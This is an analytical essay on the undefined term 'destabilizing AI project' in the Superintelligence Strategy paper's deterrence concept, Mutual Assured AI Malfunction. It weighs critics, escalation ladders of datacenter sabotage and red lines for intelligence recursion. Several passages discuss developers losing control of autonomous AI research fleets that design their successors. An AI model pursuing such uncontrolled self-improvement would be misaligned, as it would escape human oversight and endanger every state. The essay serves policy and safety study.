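# "Destabilizing AI project": the trigger for sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

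## What is a "destabilizing AI project", and what is it supposed to trigger?

A "destabilizing AI project" is an effort to build artificial intelligence that a rival state would see as a threat to its survival and as grounds for sabotage. The phrase comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper on AI and national security by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* examines how governments will behave when one of them seems close to having superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

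*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rival governments will threaten such a project with sabotage, and says the threat could keep states from attempting one. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. MAIM is the deterrence part of a wider strategy, which also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The paper doesn't formally define "destabilizing AI project", although the threat depends on the term, so the definition in the opening sentence above is a reconstruction from the paper's usage.

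### From MAD to MAIM

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, describes deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk in order to influence what they do. For fear of a response to hold the other side back, they have to know, at least roughly, which act would bring it and believe that it would come.

The best-known case is nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction, or MAD. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built so many nuclear weapons, and hid or protected so many of them, that neither could destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack. Each could still retaliate after being hit, which strategists call second-strike capability, so a leader who launched first would in effect be destroying his own country. Early-warning systems sometimes raised false alarms, but the two sides never disagreed about what would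 count as a nuclear attack.

Under MAIM, a state's bid to dominate the others through AI is forbidden, and the response is an attack that disables the project. Hendrycks doesn't rely heavily on the nuclear parallel. In a Lawfare podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he said he uses the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and he compared MAIM to the restraint that keeps China and the United States from taking down each other's power grids.

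The main structural difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state retaliates under MAD but preempts under MAIM, which they liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state that sabotages an AI project is acting on a forecast that the project, left alone, will produce an AI that its owner either cannot control or will use to dominate everyone else. The state has to make that forecast while the project may still look much like other AI research.

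The penalty is also smaller than under MAD, where a nuclear aggressor stands to lose far more than it could gain. A state whose AI project is sabotaged mostly loses the project. This is closer to what strategists call deterrence by denial, in which an attempt is unattractive because it probably won't succeed. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argued from this that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival halt it, so a determined state might as well try.

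Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. That seems right, but it supports a more modest claim than the word "assured" suggests. The comparison with MAD leads a reader to expect that MAIM would make the race pointless, while Hendrycks and Khoja argue here only that it would slow a racer down and expose its intentions.

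### Why a rival would want to act first

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence while another watches. One possibility is that the leading state builds the system and then loses control of it, which would endanger every country, including the one watching. Hendrycks told Frazier that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he named as the three most-cited AI researchers, all think developers might lose control in a rapid, AI-driven burst of AI research.

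If the leading state keeps control, it can use the system to develop weapons. Hendrycks's examples in the interview are a missile shield good enough to blunt a rival's second strike and sensing technology that reveals where nuclear submarines are. Either would strip the rival of the protection it now gets from MAD and could give the leading state a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over all other states. Promises to use the system only for peaceful purposes would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

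In both cases the watching state ends up worse off than if the project had failed, so it has a motive to make the project fail. The argument's main strength is that the state doesn't need to work out which case is more likely. A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), which announced the paper, pointed out that even a government that thinks loss of control is science fiction has reason to act, as long as it believes superintelligence is possible.

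But the project might also produce nothing remarkable, or go ahead on terms the rival can accept. Hendrycks acknowledged in the interview that states could accept a project that clearly shared its benefits or was more multilateral. Sabotage is also dangerous, because the victim may retaliate. Another commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argued that China's leaders had no reason to think the United States could reach superintelligence, and that they would do better to put more money into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, than to risk uncontrollable escalation over "a possibility of a maybe".

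Hendrycks and Khoja answer such doubts by arguing that states cannot rest their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about where their research is heading, and that intelligence and cyber agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This is convincing as a case for preparation, which takes few resources and is deniable, but less so as a case for carrying out an attack, because a mistaken forecast could start a war over a project that would never have threatened anybody.

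The argument therefore covers only projects that would produce an AI powerful enough to endanger other states if nobody interfered. In the phrase "destabilizing AI project", only the word "destabilizing" can express that condition.

### How the authors use the phrase

In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the answer to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", then write of the relative ease of sabotaging "a destabilizing AI project". They seem to treat the two expressions as interchangeable. But a bid refers to what a state intends, while "destabilizing" describes a project's effect on the balance of power. A company with only commercial aims could upset that balance, and a government intent on ruling the world could run a project too weak to affect it.

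The paper was posted on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April, and its executive summary exists in two wordings. In the early one, which Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the later one, they may threaten to sabotage "destabilizing AI projects". "Competing" would cover almost any AI work in a rival country, including chatbots, while "destabilizing" covers only some of it. The later wording also replaces sabotage with a threat of sabotage, which matters for deterrence because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

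The early summary already ends with a call for "detecting and deterring destabilizing AI projects", so the new wording only made one inconsistent sentence match the narrower term and is not evidence of a change in doctrine.

In the chapter on MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody disables a datacenter that merely runs consumer services. The category is meant to exclude most AI activity. A project can also be dangerous without being destabilizing. Hendrycks told Frazier that an AI with expert skill in biology would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but would not necessarily give one superpower a reason to sabotage another, since both would want to keep such skills from spreading.

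*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to defining the term when it says that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival thinks the risk unacceptable. The trigger is therefore a rival's belief about the project. A harmless project counts as destabilizing if a rival misreads it as a bid for dominance, and a dangerous one that no rival has noticed will bring no response. Developers cannot tell whether their project is destabilizing by inspecting it themselves, because the answer depends on what rival governments think of it.

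The word "any" also means that the decision rests with the most nervous rival that has the means to act. If five capable states each independently had a one-in-ten chance of finding a project unacceptable, the chance that at least one would object would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real governments watch one another and share intelligence, so their judgments are not independent, but adding another rival can raise this figure but not lower it. A project that Beijing could tolerate might still alarm Moscow. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about states with weak AI programs, which might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

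Hendrycks and Khoja later came closer to a working definition when they wrote of AI projects that states "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". This still depends on the rival's perception, but the threat must now be imminent. In keeping with that change, their reply calls the sabotage "preemptive", where the original paper called it "preventive". Strategists usually distinguish preemption, a strike against an attack that is about to come, from prevention, a strike against a danger that may develop later. Preemption is much easier to justify. It is not obvious which term describes an attack on an AI project that is perhaps a year from superintelligence.

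Restatements of the argument are also vague about when rivals would act. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, they act against "a project to build superintelligence", a description that fits from the project's first day. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an outside analysis from IAPS, describes them stopping a state that is racing toward superintelligence. But in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay announcing the paper, the emergency comes when a nation is "on the cusp" of wielding it. Years could separate a project's first day from that point, and a government trying not to trigger sabotage would need to know which was meant.

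### What the rival is supposed to do

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". It arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical strikes on infrastructure, and wider hostilities. Hendrycks told Frazier that he thought physical strikes would be "pretty needless", since milder means would work. The paper also recommends placing datacenters far from cities, so that an attack on one does as little harm as possible to people nearby.

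"Superintelligence Strategy" calls for both sides to know the escalation ladder in advance. A government that discovers an intrusion into one of its AI projects should be able to recognize it as a limited warning about that project, not the start of a war. Espionage differs somewhat from the other rungs. States routinely spy on one another's technology, and a project doesn't have to be destabilizing to attract spies, so the term "destabilizing" starts to matter when a state moves from watching a project to damaging it.

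Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication has failed, the lower rungs also serve to signal to a state that it has crossed a line. A government might thus learn that its project was destabilizing only when something in it broke, and only if it realized that a rival was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter by itself. That is plausible for deterrence in general, but a government can't learn where the line is from sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical fault.

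In the sixth of the frequently asked questions that accompany the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are describing a dynamic between states and do not advocate attacks. In the interview, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and did not claim that China was already thinking this way. But in the paper's abstract, he and his colleagues make the stronger claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers.

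Others have read *Superintelligence Strategy* as a recommendation. Varun Krovi, who headed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, said in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* that the paper was "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action". In a mostly admiring comment on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a reader complained that the authors repeatedly presented what they wanted to happen as inevitable.

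The complaint has some merit, though it doesn't show that *Superintelligence Strategy* urges attacks. The paper does advise states to make the threat of sabotage clearer and more credible. That advice makes the missing definition a problem, because a government that means to issue the threat has to be able to tell its rivals which projects it covers. If the paper only predicted how frightened governments will behave, "destabilizing" could mean whatever those governments turn out to find intolerable, and nobody would need to define it beforehand.

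## Which AI projects would count?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two kinds of project that rivals would want to stop, though it doesn't list forbidden projects. One is a bid for strategic monopoly. The other is an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs does AI research without human researchers and designs the next generation of AIs. A project can be one without being the other, because a bid for monopoly depends on what a state wants and a recursion on what its computers are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the two to go together, since they consider a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance.

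### Strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from what they call "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat any rival in a conventional or cyber war, but the rival could still respond with nuclear weapons. Under a strategic monopoly, the rival would no longer have the option of a nuclear response.

A state would achieve either through "superweapons", new weapons that AI scientists and engineers would invent. Hendrycks and Khoja mention next-generation drones and cyberweapons capable of comprehensive destruction, which would fit subnuclear dominance, and advanced missile defenses, which would threaten the nuclear balance. They worry less about any one weapon than about how quickly a state with superintelligence could keep developing and fielding new ones.

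A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the AI race, shows why the nuclear balance matters so much. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the cost of nuclear war, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

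V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike's chance of success, π, is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth 910. At 90 percent, a prize of about 12 is enough. Better drones would leave π roughly unchanged. A working missile shield would raise it, making a rival that had been safe for decades a tempting target.

It is less clear whether a project would trigger sabotage if it promised only subnuclear dominance, which would leave rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which is a much lower threshold than the loss of a nuclear deterrent. A rival that took this sentence literally could object to a project long before it put any country's missile submarines at risk.

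### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a world-class AI researcher and works at 100 times human pace. Multiplying those numbers gives the equivalent of a million researchers. But their argument requires only a tenfold speedup in overall progress, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year, so it allows for large bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

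A speedup of this size would turn a small lead into a large one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States and saw little sign of the kind of lead that would let one country dominate the other. Suppose the leader begins a recursion today and immediately speeds up tenfold, while a rival six months behind continues at the old pace. The rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader is now. In that time the leader makes 10 × 0.5 = 5 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, so the six-month gap in capability becomes a five-year gap.

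The example assumes that the speedup arrives all at once and lasts, and that the rival doesn't steal or copy anything. With a twofold speedup, the rival would end up only one year behind. If it stole the leader's best model after three months, it would gain almost three years of progress and catch up, at least briefly. If it instead started an equally fast recursion when it reached the leader's old position, it would still be six months behind on the calendar, but that gap would now represent five years of progress.

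A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article made the same point without the numbers, arguing that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability during a recursion. According to the commenter, this makes attempting a recursion a "bid for dominance" in the paper's sense, while other AI development might not be. On this reading, the state's intentions hardly matter, because a company that started a recursion only to beat its commercial competitors would open the same gap.

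### Six projects

A government crash program to build superintelligence is the clearest case. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it as a new "Manhattan Project" and argue that it rests on the assumption that rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, when they could act to prevent it. The attempt counts even if it fails. In one outcome they sketch, the American project escapes sabotage and keeps control of a recursion but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and Beijing still condemns it as a severe escalation.

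The paper doesn't specify when the attempt begins. It could be when the government announces the program, when construction starts, or when the AIs take over the research. The paper also doesn't specify whether a program counts if its stated goal falls short of superintelligence. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches capable humans (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A rival might reasonably see such a program as the first stage of a superintelligence project.

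A secret, fully autonomous research fleet also counts. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a "huge fleet" of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own, disruption "would clearly be warranted". They do not make secrecy a condition, so a publicly known national project of this kind would count too, although secrecy would leave rivals guessing at its speed and probably assuming the worst. They give little indication of how large the fleet would have to be. Another commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently one of the paper's authors, mentioned thousands of AIs, but it is unclear whether fifty would be tolerable.

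An ordinary frontier training run, in which human researchers direct the training of a company's most capable model yet, seems to fall outside the category, because the definition of a recursion in *Superintelligence Strategy* excludes AI-assisted research. Wildeford and Delaney overstate what the paper requires when they write that, for MAIM to work, states would have to start treating frontier training runs or the building of large datacenters as acts of war. Still, one of those runs could produce the first model able to replace its own developers. The paper's definition covers using that model to develop its successor, but leaves open whether training the model itself would already be grounds for sabotage.

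The advice is to spare datacenters that serve consumers, but a datacenter's use can change without any change to the building. The same chips that answer customers' questions during the day could run copies of an AI researcher at night. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections partly for this reason. They don't say how to treat a datacenter that does both, or how much of its capacity could go to autonomous research before it lost its protection.

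Hardening a datacenter against attack is more contentious. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could threaten to maim a project for trying to build a large underground datacenter. The trigger would then be the construction itself, regardless of what the computers inside were doing.

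Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, recommend nearly the opposite. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can expect a first strike on it to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look to resilience to deter conflict, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Under this approach a bunker would help prevent war, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it would be a step toward war.

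Even supporters of MAIM want enough security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and only level 5 can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. IAPS lists staying below level 5 among the policies that would suit someone who favors MAIM. A company could then keep out criminals but not a rival superpower. This compromise would require a government to deliberately leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main adversary.

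In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a slow recursion under multilateral supervision. This is the most revealing of the six cases because the AIs might be doing exactly what the secret fleet does. A slow pace gives people time to notice mistakes and rivals time to object. Openness means rivals don't have to plan around their worst guess, and shared supervision makes it harder for one state to keep the results for itself. The same technical activity can be destabilizing or acceptable depending on its pace, its secrecy and who oversees it, so no list of forbidden techniques could define a "destabilizing AI project."

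"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't specify how slow a recursion must be, or who must help supervise it, to avoid being destabilizing. If a project becomes destabilizing whenever any capable rival finds it intolerable, then a recursion that the United States and China ran together could still be destabilizing for Russia.

### Three critical capabilities, and why "AGI" is not one

In the frequently asked questions, Hendrycks and colleagues name three critical capabilities to watch for in AI systems: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Only autonomous research is directly connected to the trigger for sabotage, because it makes a recursion possible. Even then, having the capability is different from using it, since a developer could use a model capable of autonomous research only as an assistant.

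Virology is mainly relevant to the effort to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, while cyberattack is relevant both to that effort and to the trigger for sabotage. An AI that helps criminals hack hospitals is a problem for all governments, but a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure is one of the superweapons that would make a state dominant. Cyberattack capability would therefore count toward the trigger only if it were extreme, and the paper does not define that threshold.

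Hendrycks and colleagues reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term is too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, calling it "vacuous" and conceding that a threat of sabotage tied to it would not effectively shape a rival's expectations. The academic literature supports this criticism, since definitions vary even between papers by the same researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an AGI as at least as proficient as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains. A year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) required only that it match such humans on most cognitive tasks.

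Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that a few researchers believe AGI has already arrived. If a state threatened to sabotage any project that reached AGI, an attack could already be overdue or still be two decades away. "Fully autonomous AI research" is at least an activity that an observer could in principle detect in a datacenter.

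### Would superintelligence bring domination?

If superintelligence would not let its owner dominate other states, far fewer projects would count as destabilizing. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that it would. Progress may be gradual enough that no country gets far ahead. A country that falls behind could steal the leader's models. And states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a rival with better AI.

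Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that there may be no single level of AI that confers dominance. If levels of capability were numbered, a country with a level 30 AI might overwhelm one whose best AI was at level 15, but not one whose best was at level 29. They also argue that a recursion makes it less likely that anyone will be left in control, and a state cannot dominate others with an AI it doesn't control. This is a good reason not to start a recursion, but it would not reassure a rival, because the uncontrolled AI would endanger the rival too.

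Mazarr doubts that the decisive moment would ever come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand incremental steps, at different times in different fields, and points out that scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things. He may be right about factories, but his argument is weakest against a recursion. Software research doesn't have to wait for production, so a tenfold speedup there could turn many small steps into a large gap before the rest of the economy caught up.

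The survival of nuclear deterrence seems to me the stronger objection to strategic monopoly.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. IAPS similarly argues that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack, such as miniature drones that jam missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, puts the loser's payoff at about zero on the grounds that aligned AGI would give the leader absolute domination, a figure that is too low if Fearon is right.

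One commenter defending MAIM agreed that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's is what endangers the state, and that states would have less reason to maim if they were confident the gap would stay small. The remaining dispute is over whether a recursion would open a large gap, and whether a nuclear arsenal would still protect the state that fell behind.

Rivals also have to act before anyone knows the answer. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Delaney expressed doubts in his article with Wildeford, but in his later analysis for IAPS he estimated a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

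### Who is the aggressor?

Soon after the paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that a state threatening to sabotage it is trying to preserve a balance of power.

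Rehman and colleagues have the stronger argument about the word "coercive". Coercion means threatening harm to change what someone does, and all deterrent threats do this, including the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that coercion can be justified as self-defense. But that defense works only if the project really is a bid for dominance or risks a loss of control. Even by their standards, a state that wrecked a harmless commercial project by mistake would be the aggressor. They therefore cannot use the claim of self-defense to show that a project is destabilizing, because the claim is valid only if the project is destabilizing.

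Wildeford and Delaney observe that states now see AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable. IAPS adds that cyberattacks are already common, so missiles would violate existing norms much more than malware would. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. That is true, but governments had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city by the time they adopted MAD, and a comparable demonstration of superintelligence might come too late for anyone to act on it.

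Mazarr finds little sign that the shift has begun. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. He proposes a formal promise between the two countries not to preempt each other's AI progress, under which sabotage itself would be the violation.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They think war would be more likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. On that view, rivals would be far more likely to attack if they could see such self-improvement under way than if a government had only declared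 its ambition to win the AI race.

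## Is the trigger too vague to deter anyone?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, drew up a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence and applied it to MAIM. Three concern the red line, the threshold that triggers a response when crossed. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern the threat itself. The state making it must have the capability and the will to carry it out, the penalty must outweigh what the other side could gain, and the other side must respond to incentives.

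Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's major problem. A rival's ability to monitor it depends partly on spies and inspectors. But however good they are, the line can fail, either because a state can reach superintelligence without crossing it or because nobody can say where it is.

It is hard to write a trigger that is both clear and closely tied to the danger. "No bids for dominance" covers everything a rival fears, but an AI laboratory manager would learn very little from it. A limit on a model's test score would be easy to announce, but a harmless model could exceed it and a dangerous one could stay under it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over red lines for automated research. One of them, a forecaster, said that a line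 becomes more "decoupled" from the danger behind it as it becomes more concrete.

### Small steps and side effects

Abecassis objects that MAIM invites salami slicing, in which a state approaches a forbidden outcome in steps that are each too small to justify a response. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same objection, and ask at what point China should decide that a gradual US move toward superintelligence has gone too far.

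Suppose each new model speeds up a company's AI research by 7 percent. No single model would justify an attack, but after 34 of them progress would be ten times as fast as at the start (1.07³⁴ ≈ 10). Hendrycks and colleagues have a tenfold speedup in mind when they warn about an intelligence recursion. The company could get there without planning to deceive anyone. Abecassis expects the help AI researchers get from models to increase smoothly in the ordinary course of business.

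He also points out that developers improve models broadly. A company that wants the best programming model on the market will probably end up with one that is also better at AI research, even if it wasn't aiming for that. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also extend a model's abilities after its main training, with further training or with software that helps it carry out long tasks. A red line based on capability would therefore have to cover most advanced AI development, or it would miss the models that make a recursion possible.

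The paper's defenders can answer this objection fairly well by forbidding a use of AI rather than a capability. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who seems to be one of the paper's authors called a recursion an AI "application". Under that rule, a company may build a model capable of autonomous research as long as it doesn't use thousands of copies of the model to develop their successors.

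The drawback is that this line comes very late. Abecassis writes that a state that waits until such systems are deployed is reacting as late as it could. He cites the view that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Even if they are right about the typical case, a rival can't know in advance that its own case is typical, so it has a reason to act before the line is crossed.

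Some critics also object that the trigger is subjective and invites miscalculation, because it depends on a rival's judgment. This problem is separate from vagueness, and more precise wording would only partly solve it. A government could publish an exact threshold and still attack a project below it if the project frightened its leaders enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize some of this difficulty. They list defining escalation thresholds among their "wicked problems", a planning term for problems with no agreed formulation and no final solution.

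Communicating the trigger also involves more people than it did in the nuclear case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that under AI deterrence, as in nuclear security, there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Private companies run most of the leading AI projects, so a warning from one foreign ministry to another would have to reach the company staff who decide what to run in a datacenter.

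### The case for an imprecise line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does have a red line, since the original paper identifies an intelligence recursion as an activity worth deterring. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expected it to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

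Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require precise lines announced in advance. Such lines are one way to shape a rival's perception of risk, but strategic ambiguity (deliberate vagueness about what would bring a response) and continuing communication can also shape it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is American cyber deterrence. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, which constrains people with deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable". They say tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and that it is particularly fragile.

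They accept that a threshold can be too vague to be useful. But they expect governments to start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through detailed talks about how each would respond to specific developments, with early sabotage as a last resort. If a recursion is too close to superintelligence to serve as a trigger, the inspections and other transparency measures they propose could support an earlier line.

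Ambiguity does have an advantage against salami slicing. A developer who knows exactly where the line is can safely go up to it, but when the line is uncertain, every step is risky. Suppose each of the 34 steps in the earlier example has a 3 percent chance of provoking sabotage. The chance of completing all 34 without being sabotaged is 0.97³⁴, or about 36 percent. A government that planned the whole route in advance might well be deterred. But a government that decided one step at a time would face only a 3 percent risk at each decision, and might accept that risk every time.

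### Do the analogies hold?

The cyber example is weaker than it looks, because the damage from a cyberattack is visible afterward. If an attack cut power across Texas, Washington could count the deaths and losses before deciding whether the attack was serious enough to retaliate. A state considering sabotage of an AI project has only a forecast, and doubt about whether any harm is coming is harder to tolerate than doubt about how much harm is too much.

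American cyber deterrence also works only against the most severe attacks. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, although that may be partly because no rival has had a strong enough reason to. Lesser intrusions are routine. A vague threat that deters only catastrophic attacks leaves plenty of room for salami slicing.

The same nuclear threat can also protect an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review, an official statement of nuclear policy, left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before it disabled an American datacenter with malware. So an ambiguous line might deter the saboteur as well as the developer, and we can't tell from the argument for ambiguity which of them would back down.

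Abecassis illustrates his framework with Taiwan, a better-known case of strategic ambiguity. The United States doesn't say whether it would fight for the island, so the ambiguity is about its response. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack, which would be hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM would have to deter states with an ambiguous trigger, which is harder because a state that wants to comply doesn't know what to avoid.

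The legal analogy breaks down because the rival that feels threatened, not a court, would decide whether an AI project was destabilizing, and it would have no earlier cases to learn from. A driver doesn't know exactly what "reasonable" care requires either, but a court will eventually rule on it, and lawyers can predict the ruling fairly well from thousands of earlier ones.

Talks could help clarify what counts as a destabilizing AI project, as a court would clarify a vague law. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article proposed official and unofficial dialogues through which red lines could evolve. However, a state that is behind in AI has an incentive to exaggerate. If China said that it would regard any large speedup in American AI research as intolerable, the United States could not easily tell a sincere warning from an attempt to slow down the leader. Early sabotage would be more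 convincing because it takes resources and carries risks, which may be why Hendrycks and Khoja keep it in reserve. But a policy meant to prevent sabotage would then rely on some sabotage to make its red lines clear.

I therefore accept Hendrycks and Khoja's general point that deterrence can work without precise lines, but not the conclusion that it would work here. Their better argument is that a recursion is a fairly definite activity. Whether that is true depends on what automated AI research looks like in practice, and by late 2026 there is evidence about it.

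### Is "fully autonomous" a point or the end of a slope?

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected AI to automate their work gradually, first speeding up human researchers, then handling parts of a project under human direction, and finally carrying out the whole research cycle alone. A recursion in the paper's sense belongs to the last stage. One interviewee at an AI company thought self-improvement was already happening bit by bit, and objected to the "all or nothing view" that somebody will one day try it and get it working.

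The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, which let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. The resulting assessment, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic's AI capabilities have recently been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

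Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If both matter equally, a simple model is

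rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling the rate requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current boost to labor at perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

The tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues describe applies to overall progress, whereas here a tenfold boost to labor has only doubled overall progress. The research also isn't fully autonomous, so it does not count as a recursion. But even a doubled pace would widen the leader's advantage over a rival that didn't accelerate, so the gap that makes a recursion threatening can start to open well before any project meets the definition of one.

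There is also evidence that the last part of the slope may be the hardest. METR's November 2026 update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They have progressed fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly in work such as choosing a research direction.

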